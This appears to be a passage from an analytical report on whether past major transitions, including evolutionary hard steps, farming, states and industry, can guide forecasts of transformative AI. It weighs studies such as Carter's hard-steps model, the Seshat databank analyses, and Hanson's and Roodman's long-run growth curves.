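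Extinctions may have removed the evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once. More than a billion years ago, in the line that produced plants, a captured photosynthetic bacterium became a permanent part of the cell. An amoeba called *Paulinella* made a similar capture, of a different bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Until biologists recognised this second capture, they had long thought the first was the only one. They know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived a billion years ago and died out, their fossils would almost certainly not have revealed a second capture. Other eukaryote-like cells could have disappeared in the same way.

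The first organisms to take an evolutionary step may also prevent others from repeating it. Bacteria evolved to live on light at least twice, using two kinds of pigment. One modelling study suggests that each kind works better in different conditions, so neither could displace the other, but each could outcompete newcomers that resembled it. That would explain why this step is rare. Humans may likewise have prevented other species from evolving human-like intelligence, although researchers dispute whether we drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

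Finally, a step can destroy the conditions that made it possible, which some biologists call pulling up the ladder. Life began when the air had no oxygen, and oxygen would probably have prevented it. Photosynthetic bacteria later filled the air with oxygen, so life could hardly begin again in the same way.

These arguments show that a step can be unique without being improbable, but they don't show that any of the five was likely. For example, *Paulinella* shows that a capture can happen twice, but not that the eukaryotic cell arose twice. Some of the proposals are also disputed. Booth and Doolittle suggested that several eukaryote-like lineages may once have existed, but they considered it ecologically naive to suppose that the surviving lineage had driven the others extinct through competition.

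### Environmental windows

If the steps were fairly likely, something else must have delayed them. Carter couldn't think of a reason for the delay, but Mills and colleagues say that people who study Earth's past easily can. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen began to accumulate between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago and settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues compare this history with what each step required.

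| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001% to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1% to 1% | Disputed, but probably not before 2.2 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | About 420 to 400 million years ago |
| Industry based on burning fuel | At least 88% | About the same time |

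The two earliest steps did not need oxygen in the air, so their timing needs a different explanation. Life could not begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until the end of meteorite impacts violent enough to sterilise the planet. Photosynthetic bacteria may have needed the sea to cool below about 70°C, although many climate modellers think it was never that hot in the relevant period. They may instead have needed more land and fresh water.

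On this view, Earth passed through a sequence of environmental windows, each opening when the planet became suitable for a new kind of life. Humans appeared late because their window opened late. Mills and colleagues say that an open window removes an obstacle to a step but does not cause it, because evolution still has to produce the new organism.

Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007, and accepted that if something unrelated to life had kept it low, the useful period would be much shorter and the number of hard steps would fall back to one or two. But he preferred the palaeontologist William Schopf's explanation that life itself raised the oxygen level. In this account, sex made evolution faster, more varied organisms appeared, and the burial of their remains removed carbon that would otherwise have combined with oxygen. The rise in oxygen would then be a by-product of a hard step,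 and the late window would be partly a result of luck.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the environmental changes were themselves likely. Mills and colleagues argue that once bacteria were releasing oxygen, the first great rise in oxygen was only a matter of time, possibly 100,000 years or possibly hundreds of millions. Some models of the Earth's chemistry suggest that the same is true of the later rise. Mills and colleagues concede that if such changes were improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

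They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, but they claim to have found a testable alternative. Telescopes may eventually test it by showing what the air of other Earth-like planets contains. If photosynthesis is a hard step, oxygen-rich air should be rare, even if simpler life is common. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on planets that are old enough.

Another possible explanation for the delay is that frequent disasters kept undoing evolutionary progress. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, examines this idea and extends Carter's model to include such disasters.

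Mills and colleagues have a good answer to Carter's claim that nothing could have delayed us. Their answer weakens his argument considerably but does not show that the steps were easy. The spacing of the steps can't settle the question, because the model allows so much scatter and a sequence of windows could also produce roughly even gaps.

### What anyone could have seen in advance

If the steps were rare accidents, there was no precursor that could have shown one was about to happen. In Carter's model, each step has the same chance of happening at any time, so the million years before a step need not have differed in any relevant way from the million years before that.

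The even spacing would not have helped anyone predict the next step either, because it appears only on planets that eventually complete every step, and nobody can know in advance which planets those are. On most young planets where two hard steps have occurred about 0.9 billion years apart, the third never comes, so an observer there would usually be wrong to predict it after the same interval. A forecaster who averages the gaps between past transitions and concludes that the next one is due makes the same mistake.

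Forecasting has better prospects if conditions controlled the steps. A visitor 3 billion years ago who knew how much oxygen large animals use could have measured the air and ruled out anything like a human being for a long time. An enabling condition like this gives the earliest date an event could happen, but not the date it is likely to happen. The air has been suitable for people for about 400 million years, and *Homo sapiens* appeared only at the end of that period.

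The visitor would also have had to know what each step required, which can be hard to tell even in hindsight. Biologists still do not know how much oxygen the first animals needed. In one experiment, researchers grew clusters of yeast cells at different oxygen levels. The clusters became much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but at 27% they stayed closer to their original size. A little oxygen may therefore have held back the evolution of large bodies, although yeast may be a poor guide because the ancestors of animals could probably stir the water around them. The visitor could have been wrong to assume that more oxygen always brought animals closer.

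### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

The doubt about luck also applies to a popular argument about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom object that this assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

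In one possible world, evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets with life. In another, it does so on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both worlds, people who look into their own origins will find that evolution produced their ancestors, since otherwise they would not be there to look. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. Carter compared it to investigating the loss of wheat from a barn with a trap too small for rats. A mouse in that trap is no evidence that mice, rather than rats, did most of the damage.

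So on one way of reasoning, we can learn very little about how hard intelligence is to produce from the fact that it evolved here. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain how a rival way differs. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You know this and find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for the larger group, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

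The self-indication assumption favours the world in which intelligence evolves easily, because that world contains vastly more observers like us. It does so by such a large margin that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom note that it also makes you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you gave that any probability to begin with. Some philosophers accept these consequences. Anyone who thinks the answer should depend on what biologists find will probably prefer the self-sampling assumption, and then has to look at the evidence in more detail.

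### What repeated evolution can still show

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own line of ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages on Earth. Repeated evolution is therefore evidence that a step came from conditions rather than chance.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently of us, after their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. If getting from a simple nervous system to this kind of intelligence took extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for it to have happened several times on one planet.

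In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that this leaves open: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows or chimpanzees and ours, or the worm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on. The last is difficult to rule out because all these animals inherited that nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom add that octopus and crow brains may work in ways that do not scale up to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess but do little else.

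The timing of the steps also limits how many could have been hard. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. The formula (t/T)ⁿ gives the same answer, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21, and for twenty steps it gives about 1%. There therefore cannot have been hundreds of hard steps, even allowing for the selection effect. Under the model, probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

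Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence moderately supports the argument about AI, but it doesn't show how quickly engineers will succeed. In 2012 they estimated that imitating evolution directly, by simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer then managed about 10^16, and they expected that even a century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

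## Checking for common causes of farming, states and industry

Farming, states and industry are better comparisons for transformative AI than the first complex cell, because people brought them about through learning and invention. But they differ greatly as evidence about causes. Farming began independently in many places and large states in several, but industry began once and then spread. Researchers with many separate cases can check whether a supposed cause was present each time and absent where nothing happened, which is impossible with only one case.

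### Farming after the ice age

People began to farm in about a dozen separate regions of the Old and New Worlds. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, note that this happened after the climate stabilised at the end of the last ice age. People had lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years before that, so the similar timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

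In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed that farming had been impossible during the ice age and became almost compulsory afterwards. Ice-age air was dry and low in carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow, and the climate changed so fast that no group could safely depend on a few crops. Once the climate was stable, groups that got more food from each piece of land could support more people, and their neighbours had to copy them or be displaced.

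The stable climate in the first half of this explanation is an enabling condition, as oxygen is for animals. Regions still started farming thousands of years apart after the climate stabilized, so the competition in the second half must have worked at very different speeds. Although the dozen regions are separate trials of what people do in a stable climate, they can't separately test whether stability caused farming, because the climate stabilized in all of them together when the ice age ended.

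The economist Andrea Matranga looked for a cause that differed from place to place. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), he argues that the seasons became more extreme in some regions, so that food was plentiful for part of the year and scarce for the rest. In his account, people there stored food and settled near their stores, which made it easy to start planting. Matranga counts seven independent inventions of farming. He compared past climates with the dates at which farming began around the world, and found that people were more likely to invent or adopt farming where the seasons were more extreme. This is a better test than the timing alone, because the comparison could have contradicted his explanation. However, neighbouring places share both weather and ideas, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than locations.

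Evidence from the Levant shows that people could settle before they farmed. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) dates the first permanent settlements there, and the harvesting of wild barley and wheat, to between 24,000 and 15,000 years ago. But the settlements were few and surrounded by nomadic bands, and archaeologists find no sign of hierarchy or a new division of labour. Someone who had recognised the settlements as a precursor of farming might still have waited thousands of years for farming to begin.

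### A single scale of complexity

Researchers have much better data on states. Seshat is a databank in which historians and archaeologists record what they know about past societies in a standard form. Turchin, Currie and colleagues used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018) to ask whether societies develop in similar ways. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each century they recorded 51 facts about the society there, such as whether it had judges, roads or coins. They combined these facts into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money.

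One number captured about 77% of the variation between societies. The team had expected to need two, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else. They calculated the number using principal component analysis, which combines correlated measurements into a single score that keeps as much as possible of the difference between cases.

They also checked whether the pattern held across continents. They left out one world region at a time and used the relationships among the nine characteristics in the other regions to predict each characteristic in the missing region from the other eight. On their measure, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Scores for the characteristics ranged from 0.53 for government and money to 0.84 for population. The median was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, and some predictions for regions with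 very few societies were far worse than guessing the average.

About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries were missing, and the researchers filled them with statistical estimates. Dropping incomplete records would have removed nearly half the data and left only one observation for Australia and Oceania. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, filled the gaps differently and got a similar but weaker result, with one number capturing 68% of the variation. They also found that societies fall into two broad types, and that societies of different types can have nearly the same score.

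The common pattern seems real, but it doesn't explain why societies became more complex. One number could also describe most of the difference between a rowing boat and an ocean liner, since length, crew and engine power increase together, but it wouldn't explain why people build liners. The pattern doesn't make timing easy to predict either, because in many places complexity barely changed for centuries and then jumped, and it sometimes fell sharply.

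### Size first, then writing

Shin and colleagues thought that the single score hid an order of events. They give the example of points that lie exactly along a wavy line running from left to right. The left-to-right direction captures 98% of the variation but doesn't show the wave. So they reanalyzed the same data, which they count as 414 records from 285 societies, and included the second component. It captures only 6% of the variation, but it separates growth in size from growth in writing, texts and money.

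On average, societies first grew in population and territory while their record-keeping changed little. At a complexity score of about −2.5, which Shin and colleagues call the scale threshold, writing and money began to develop faster than size. At about −0.5, the information threshold, size again began to grow faster. Shin and colleagues suggest that a society can only get so large without good records, and that better records allow it to grow further.

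The Kansai region of Japan went through the later part of this sequence quickly. Its score rose from −0.57 around AD 400 to 0.20 a century later and 1.64 by 600. By then it was acquiring a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's.

A society whose records and money are improving fast is often about to grow. This pattern comes closest to a common precursor of any in the history of states, but it has important exceptions. Upper Egypt around 3600 BC and Iceland around AD 1000 both stood near the scale threshold. Within about five centuries Egypt was a unified kingdom of nearly a million people, while Iceland never became a large state and came under the Norwegian crown. The Inca crossed the information threshold using knotted cords instead of writing to keep records, and their score for information relative to size was very low.

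Most of the American societies in the data never reached the first threshold. Shin and colleagues think the best explanation is that the Americas had few animals able to carry people or heavy loads, which made large territories hard to hold together. But their sample covers only six American places and leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. They also based their main results on reading graphs by eye, and describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers".

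The same paper gives a reason for caution about patterns in historical data. The complexity scores form two clusters, but Shin and colleagues concluded that the clustering was probably an artefact, not evidence of two stable kinds of society. Societies enter the databank at different dates and levels of development, and this alone can produce a cluster of low scores.

### What made states grow

The 2018 study described how societies differ but not why they changed. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, then compared the main explanations using 373 societies from 35 places. They chose 17 measures to represent the rival theories and tried every combination, more than 100,000 in all. For each combination, they tested how well conditions in one century predicted a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised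 its government was in the next.

| Explanation | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yield per hectare; years since farming began | Both in the best model for all three outcomes |
| The state as a provider of services | Infrastructure, irrigation, towns, markets, money, information systems | Only information systems selected, with weak effects |
| Sheer size | Population, territory | Not selected |
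| Conflict inside society | Social classes, hierarchy, cereal crops | Weak or no effect |
| Religion | Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing; human sacrifice | Weak effects |
| War between societies | Variety of weapons and armour; iron and cavalry | Both in the best model for all three outcomes |

Iron and cavalry had by far the strongest effect. The other three successful measures were less consistent. For example, the age of farming had no statistically significant effect on government, and the variety of weapons had none on size. The theories about services did badly as a group. The team compared models using a score that penalises unnecessary variables. A model that trails by 10 on this score has essentially no support, and the best models built on farming and services trailed by 23 to 63.

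For size, the best model came out as

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C

where S is a society's size now and S′ its size a century later. Size is on a scale where each extra unit means ten times larger. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming began, and C runs from 0 (neither iron nor cavalry) to 2 (both).

The negative S² term slows growth as a society gets larger, so its size settles at a level that depends on the other variables. A society that harvests 1 tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years settles at about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and at 6.0 with both, which makes it about 27 times larger. After four centuries it has moved roughly two-thirds of the way to that level.

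This fits the historical lags. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of more than a million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry did, and European colonial empires followed effective gunpowder weapons after a similar delay. The agreement only modestly supports the model, since the researchers fitted it to the same history.

Farming was a much worse predictor of when large states arose. The team looked at 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BC to see when each first had a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres. The most common delay between farming and such a state was 2,000 years, but delays varied by thousands of years, and 23% of the regions had no such state by 1500. Farming seems to have made large states possible, but new weapons look more like what triggered them.

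Some cases outside Eurasia support this reading. Several chiefdoms had long ruled separate parts of Hawaii, but soon after Western weapons arrived, one ruler, Kamehameha, used them to unite the islands. On the Great Plains, horses that spread from Mexico helped the Comanche dominate a large territory. Central Mexico, by contrast, had farming about as early as southern Europe but no animals to carry troops or supplies, and the Aztec empire stayed small in area by Eurasian standards.

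However, the strongest predictor, mounted warfare, has the fewest independent cases behind it. According to Turchin and colleagues, it began once, among stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and spread from them to everyone else. They see this as an advantage, because states cannot have caused an invention made by people who had none. But it also means that the variable mostly tracks the spread of one invention across a connected continent. Correcting statistically for contact between neighbours does not add independent cases.

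The method also cannot rule out an unmeasured common cause. If cavalry in one century helps to predict empires in a later one, then the empires did not cause the cavalry, but something else may have caused both. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study with the same databank, found that military technology depended on world population, on how well connected a region was, and on enabling advances such as iron-working and horse riding, so these are candidates for the common cause. The size and government of individual states made no major difference to the technology.

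Most of this evidence also comes from one databank, Seshat, and a circle of researchers around it. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) surveyed 127 works in cliodynamics, the attempt to model history mathematically. Turchin wrote or co-wrote about 35% of them, and about 30% engaged with Seshat. They report that critics from archaeology and economics doubt that a statistical association across societies can establish a mechanism.

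Even if the results are right, farming was one of the causes of states, not a separate product of the same process. The two are steps in a sequence in which each step makes the next possible. They do share one factor, competition between groups, which appears both in the explanation by Richerson and his co-authors and in the work on warfare. But groups competed long before farming and throughout the centuries when states did not develop further. Competition may help explain why a useful change spreads once someone has made it, but it is of very little use in forecasting when someone will make it.

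### Industry began only once

More data of this kind would not settle what caused the industrial revolution. Many countries have industrialised since, but they adopted British machines and followed Britain's example, so they cannot show what starts an industrial revolution when none has happened anywhere before.

Historians had long explained why England industrialised first by listing ways in which it differed from France. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1977), the economic historian Nick Crafts objected that this assumes England was the more likely of the two to be first. If the decisive inventions depended partly on luck, France might have had an equal or better chance beforehand and still come second. Anything that England had and France lacked would then look like a cause, whether or not it made any difference.

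A single outcome is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was. Suppose one historian thinks England had a 70% chance of being the first country to industrialise and another thinks it had a 40% chance. England's success favours the first historian's estimate by only 7 to 4. Twenty repetitions would soon show whose estimate was closer, but historians have only one case to observe.

Crafts's argument doesn't make the causes unknowable. A historian can break the large event into smaller ones and ask, for instance, why employers took up a particular machine in one county and ignored it in another. That yields many cases, and most of the modern explanations rely on evidence of this sort. They still disagree about what mattered most:

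- Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. Other historians dispute how well English workers, especially spinners, were really paid.
- Joel Mokyr gives most weight to useful knowledge. In his account, natural philosophers and skilled craftsmen increasingly shared what they knew and believed that it could improve production.
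- Oded Galor's unified growth theory treats industry as the result of a very long build-up. Larger populations produced more new technology, which fed larger populations, until technology changed so fast that education paid. Parents then had fewer children and spent more on each, and growth began to raise incomes instead of only numbers.

A forecaster in 1700 would have needed to know which of these accounts was right. They would have watched the price of labour relative to fuel if they followed Allen, contact between scholars and workshops if they followed Mokyr, and the size and schooling of the population if they followed Galor. These indicators could easily have pointed to different countries and dates. Galor's account also leaves the least room for the kind of luck Crafts had in mind, and it is the closest of the three to fitting a curve to long-run growth.

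None of the three explanations relies on a newly stable climate or on cavalry. Farming, states and industry therefore seem to have had different immediate causes, although each transition made the later ones easier. A base rate that treats them as repeated draws from one process is hard to defend.

### How missing records can change the order of events

A forecaster who gives up on causes and looks only for things that regularly come first can still go wrong. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, including several of the people who built Seshat, published *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* in *Nature*. The paper tested the idea that belief in all-knowing gods who punish wrongdoing made strangers willing to cooperate, and so allowed large societies to form. It reported that the belief came after the societies, in which case it could not have helped to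 create them.

*Nature* retracted the paper in 2021. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, Bret Beheim and colleagues had shown that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the original team had treated the missing entries as evidence that the belief was absent. The result reversed when the critics used only the existing entries or filled the gaps by standard methods.

For example, suppose a people believe in punishing gods from the year 200, grow into a large society in 600 and start to write in 800. Archaeologists can see the growth in the remains of towns, but they can learn about the belief only from texts. If they enter "absent" for every century without texts, the belief seems to begin in 800, 200 years after the growth, when it really began 400 years before it. Writing tends to arrive in societies that are already complex, so the error makes the belief look too late almost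 everywhere. Adding more societies would therefore have made the wrong answer look more certain.

The reversal also doesn't prove that belief in moralizing gods helped cause complex societies. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) later concluded that warfare, supported by the available resources, played a major role in the growth of both complex societies and moralizing religion. On that view, the two go together because they share causes, and neither produces the other. Either could still roughly indicate the other, but only while the shared causes kept operating and if people could observe both equally well.

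### Whether societies become individuals

So far, different causes have been found for different social transitions. Biology could still supply a common mechanism if people are combining into societies as cells once combined into bodies. The usual definition of a transition in individuality excludes human societies, but Carmel thinks they may be undergoing one.

He followed the world's largest society over 12,000 years and looked for three changes he had also found in the evolution of multicellular organisms and insect colonies: growing size, specialisation and inseparability (members can no longer leave and survive on their own).

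| Society | Approximate population | Number of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-age tribes | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, the leading early city-state in Mesopotamia | 40,000, or 90,000 with its hinterland | More than 10 |
| Early Egypt | 0.9 million at unification | More than 60 by about 3,900 years ago |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Large modern states | Over a billion in China | Thousands (5,412 on one American list) |

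Carmel's method favours these striking increases. He records each new high and leaves out the declines, so his series for size cannot go down. He has no direct measurements of inseparability from the distant past and infers it mostly from specialisation. The three changes are therefore closer to two separate ones, and both would also appear if societies had simply got bigger and richer.

Carmel acknowledges a more basic difference in how labour is divided. When cells or insects form a new individual, the first division is between members that reproduce and members that don't, and it appears in groups of only hundreds. Human societies develop every other kind of specialisation first and have never developed this one, even with a billion members. Carmel attributes this to culture, which passes between unrelated people as well as from parent to child. In his account, societies can therefore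 grow more complex when their members change what they do, without anyone giving up reproduction.

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, argues that human societies resemble organisms only to a limited extent. People belong to overlapping families, firms, religions and nations, whereas a liver cell belongs to one liver in one body. Human specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible, so a baker can retrain as a nurse. Cells and other components of a larger whole tend to become simpler, losing parts of their own as the whole takes over their functions, but there is little sign that this has happened to people.

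McShea's remaining reason concerns natural selection, and Nejad Kourki (2025) considers it decisive in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*. Selection can favour things that last longer, grow larger or leave more offspring. An aspen clone that spreads over a hillside, for example, beats its rivals by growing. Only reproduction produces many slightly different copies for selection to act on, generation after generation, and McShea and Nejad Kourki hold that complex adaptations need this. Societies sometimes found daughter societies, but they mostly succeed by growing, as the aspen does. They spread and absorb others, as when an empire conquers its neighbours.

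Some researchers have tried to defend the comparison by changing what counts as the individual. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod proposed groups of cultural traditions, such as the linked skills of making tools, hunting large animals and butchering them. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like an organism. One could also loosen the theory to require only that groups become more cohesive, but he argues that this would remove its explanatory part. The theory explains how new reproducing individuals arise, so it can't explain much about things that hardly reproduce.

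McShea is probably right about the mechanism, but his claim about how societies evolve still lacks measurements. He calls his own judgements impressionistic and says a proper test would need rates of reproduction, growth and survival for both human societies and organisms that went through a transition.

Carmel offers four predictions that researchers could check sooner. As societies grow more complex, they should control their members more closely, meet more of their members' basic needs, and win a larger share of legal conflicts with them. Population should also depend less on climate. The prediction about control already faces counterexamples. Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were complex without much control from above. He adds that Victorian writers such as Herbert Spencer expected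 control to grow with complexity long before anyone had a theory of transitions in individuality. Even if the prediction came true, it would therefore be weak evidence for that theory in particular.

Nejad Kourki still allows for major transitions in human history in a broader sense, provided that their explanations come from the study of societies. One of his candidates is Turchin's proposal that military inventions made larger states possible. That may well be correct about the growth of states, but it doesn't explain how farming or industry began.

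## Fitting one growth curve to the whole of history

The agricultural and industrial revolutions may fit one pattern of growth even if they had different causes. Without relying on causes, a forecaster can estimate gross world product, the world's total output, for each past year and fit a curve to the estimates. Extending the curve might show when growth will next change as much as it did in those revolutions.

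There are two competing kinds of growth curve. One divides history into a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. The other shows a single continuous acceleration, in which the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only minor deviations from the trend.

### Growth in separate modes

Hanson (1998) took the first approach in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In his May 2000 revision, he fitted three modes, or periods in which output doubles at regular intervals, to estimates of world output since 2 million BC.

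| Mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant | Doublings of output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry looks odd, but it follows from how Hanson joins the modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

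(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When the parameter a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger. When a is close to 0, the two growth rates blend over a long period. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for industry. In this fit, the world economy of 2000, whose output doubled about every 15 years, was still halfway through a slow change to doubling every 6.3 years.

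Hanson then assumes that the next change will resemble the earlier ones. Doubling times fell by a factor of about 250 from hunting to farming and about 140 from farming to industry. His third ratio uses the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, about 150 times as long as the hunting economy took to double. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it rests on three ratios, one of which compares brain growth with economic growth. By December 2000, Hanson expected a doubling time measured in days.

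His dates for the change are much less precise. If industry brings as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it brings as many as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting only the doublings of a mode's own output while it was dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. A simpler version, which adds four modes together, gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

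Hanson also checked what he would have predicted from the data up to 1900. He would have got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but would have expected industry to become dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is less reliable for timing than for growth rates.

### One process that speeds itself up

The mechanism proposed for the rival curve is a feedback loop between population and ideas. A good idea can spread to everyone, since one farmer can copy another's plough without taking it away. Better methods produce more food, which supports more people, who have more ideas.

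Suppose a million people have 10 useful ideas a century, and each idea raises the harvest by 1%. The harvest then grows by about 10% a century, and if people live near subsistence, so does the population. Two million people would have 20 ideas a century, and their population would grow by about 20%. The growth rate therefore rises with population, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant.

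A general form of this relation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is the size of the economy or population, a sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate:

g = aYᵇ

If b is 0, the economy's size doesn't affect its growth rate, so growth is exponential, as it is within one of Hanson's modes. If b is 1, as in the example of the ideas, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If b is 0.5, the economy has to become four times as large for its growth rate to double.

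Whenever b is above 0, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. As Y grows at the rate g, Yᵇ grows at the rate bg, and so does g itself. That gives

dg/dt = bg², and therefore d(1/g)/dt = −b

So 1/g falls by b every year until it reaches zero, at which point growth is infinite. From a current growth rate of g, this takes

1/(b × g) years

If growth starts at 3% a year and b = 0.5, 1/g starts at about 33, falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero after about 67 years. Growth would be 6% after 33 years, 12% after 50 and 30% after 60, so most of the acceleration comes near the end.

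Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this equation to Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. In 1960 they fitted it to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer took the idea further, using population estimates going back a million years. By Roodman's account, Kremer was the first to test it with proper statistics, and one of his estimates of b was about 1.2.

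Roodman used world output since 10,000 BC. He added a term for depreciation and random shocks with lasting effects, so that in a simulated history the wheel might be invented a thousand years early, or never. His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of his simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047, and this median date has a standard error of 8 years. Starting the data a million years ago, or using yearly figures after 1950, moved the median by about a decade, but applying the same model to population alone gave a median of 2175.

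Roodman thinks a forecast of infinite output shows that a model has been extended too far, to a point where something it leaves out, such as natural resources, begins to matter. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up enormously or fail.

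### How well the curves predict

Most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the range that Roodman's model produces. But he fitted the model to those same observations, so this shows only that the curve can describe the past.

He also ran a harder test, predicting each observation from a model fitted only to earlier data. For the earliest dates there was often too little data to fit the model, and the fits became stable only around 1500. After that, output was higher than predicted during the first century of the industrial revolution and lower than predicted from 1960 onwards. In a comment on a post that questioned Kremer's theory, Roodman adds that a fit to the data up to 1700 gave the output of 1820 a p-value of about 0.1, which makes the industrial revolution somewhat surprising under the model but not ruled out.

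The errors also come in runs. Relative to the curve, output rose steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen at every observation since 1960. If only random shocks had pushed history off the curve, high and low results should come in no regular order. Roodman accepts that the model leaves a lot out.

The essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* makes a much stronger claim for the hyperbola, that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods would already have predicted infinite growth around the early 21st century. Roodman's test gives this little support, since his fits were unreliable until about 1500. Even recent data move the predicted date considerably. His median date for infinite growth was 2031 when he ended his series in 2000, and 2047 when he extended it to 2019.

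The formula shows why. With b = 0.55, for output to become infinite 28 years after 2019, the economy would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world economy actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate gives a date of about 2068. This rough calculation leaves out Roodman's random shocks, but it shows that his date depends on the economy returning to a curve that it has been falling behind for decades.

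Hanson's preferred model has a similar problem. Its parameters imply growth of about 5% in 2000 and 5.5% by 2020. In his own comparison, his curve missed the past data by an average of 1.7%, while the best simple hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his model because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has three.

### Whether the ancient estimates can support a curve

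Both fits depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago and how much they produced. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argues that most of these estimates are extremely unreliable. He traced Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single source. He agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and a one-off change would fit at least as well.

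Part of the early output record is assumed. Roodman assigns everyone in 10,000 BC or earlier an income of $400 a year. He fills the gaps between the few later estimates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This makes income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became better off.

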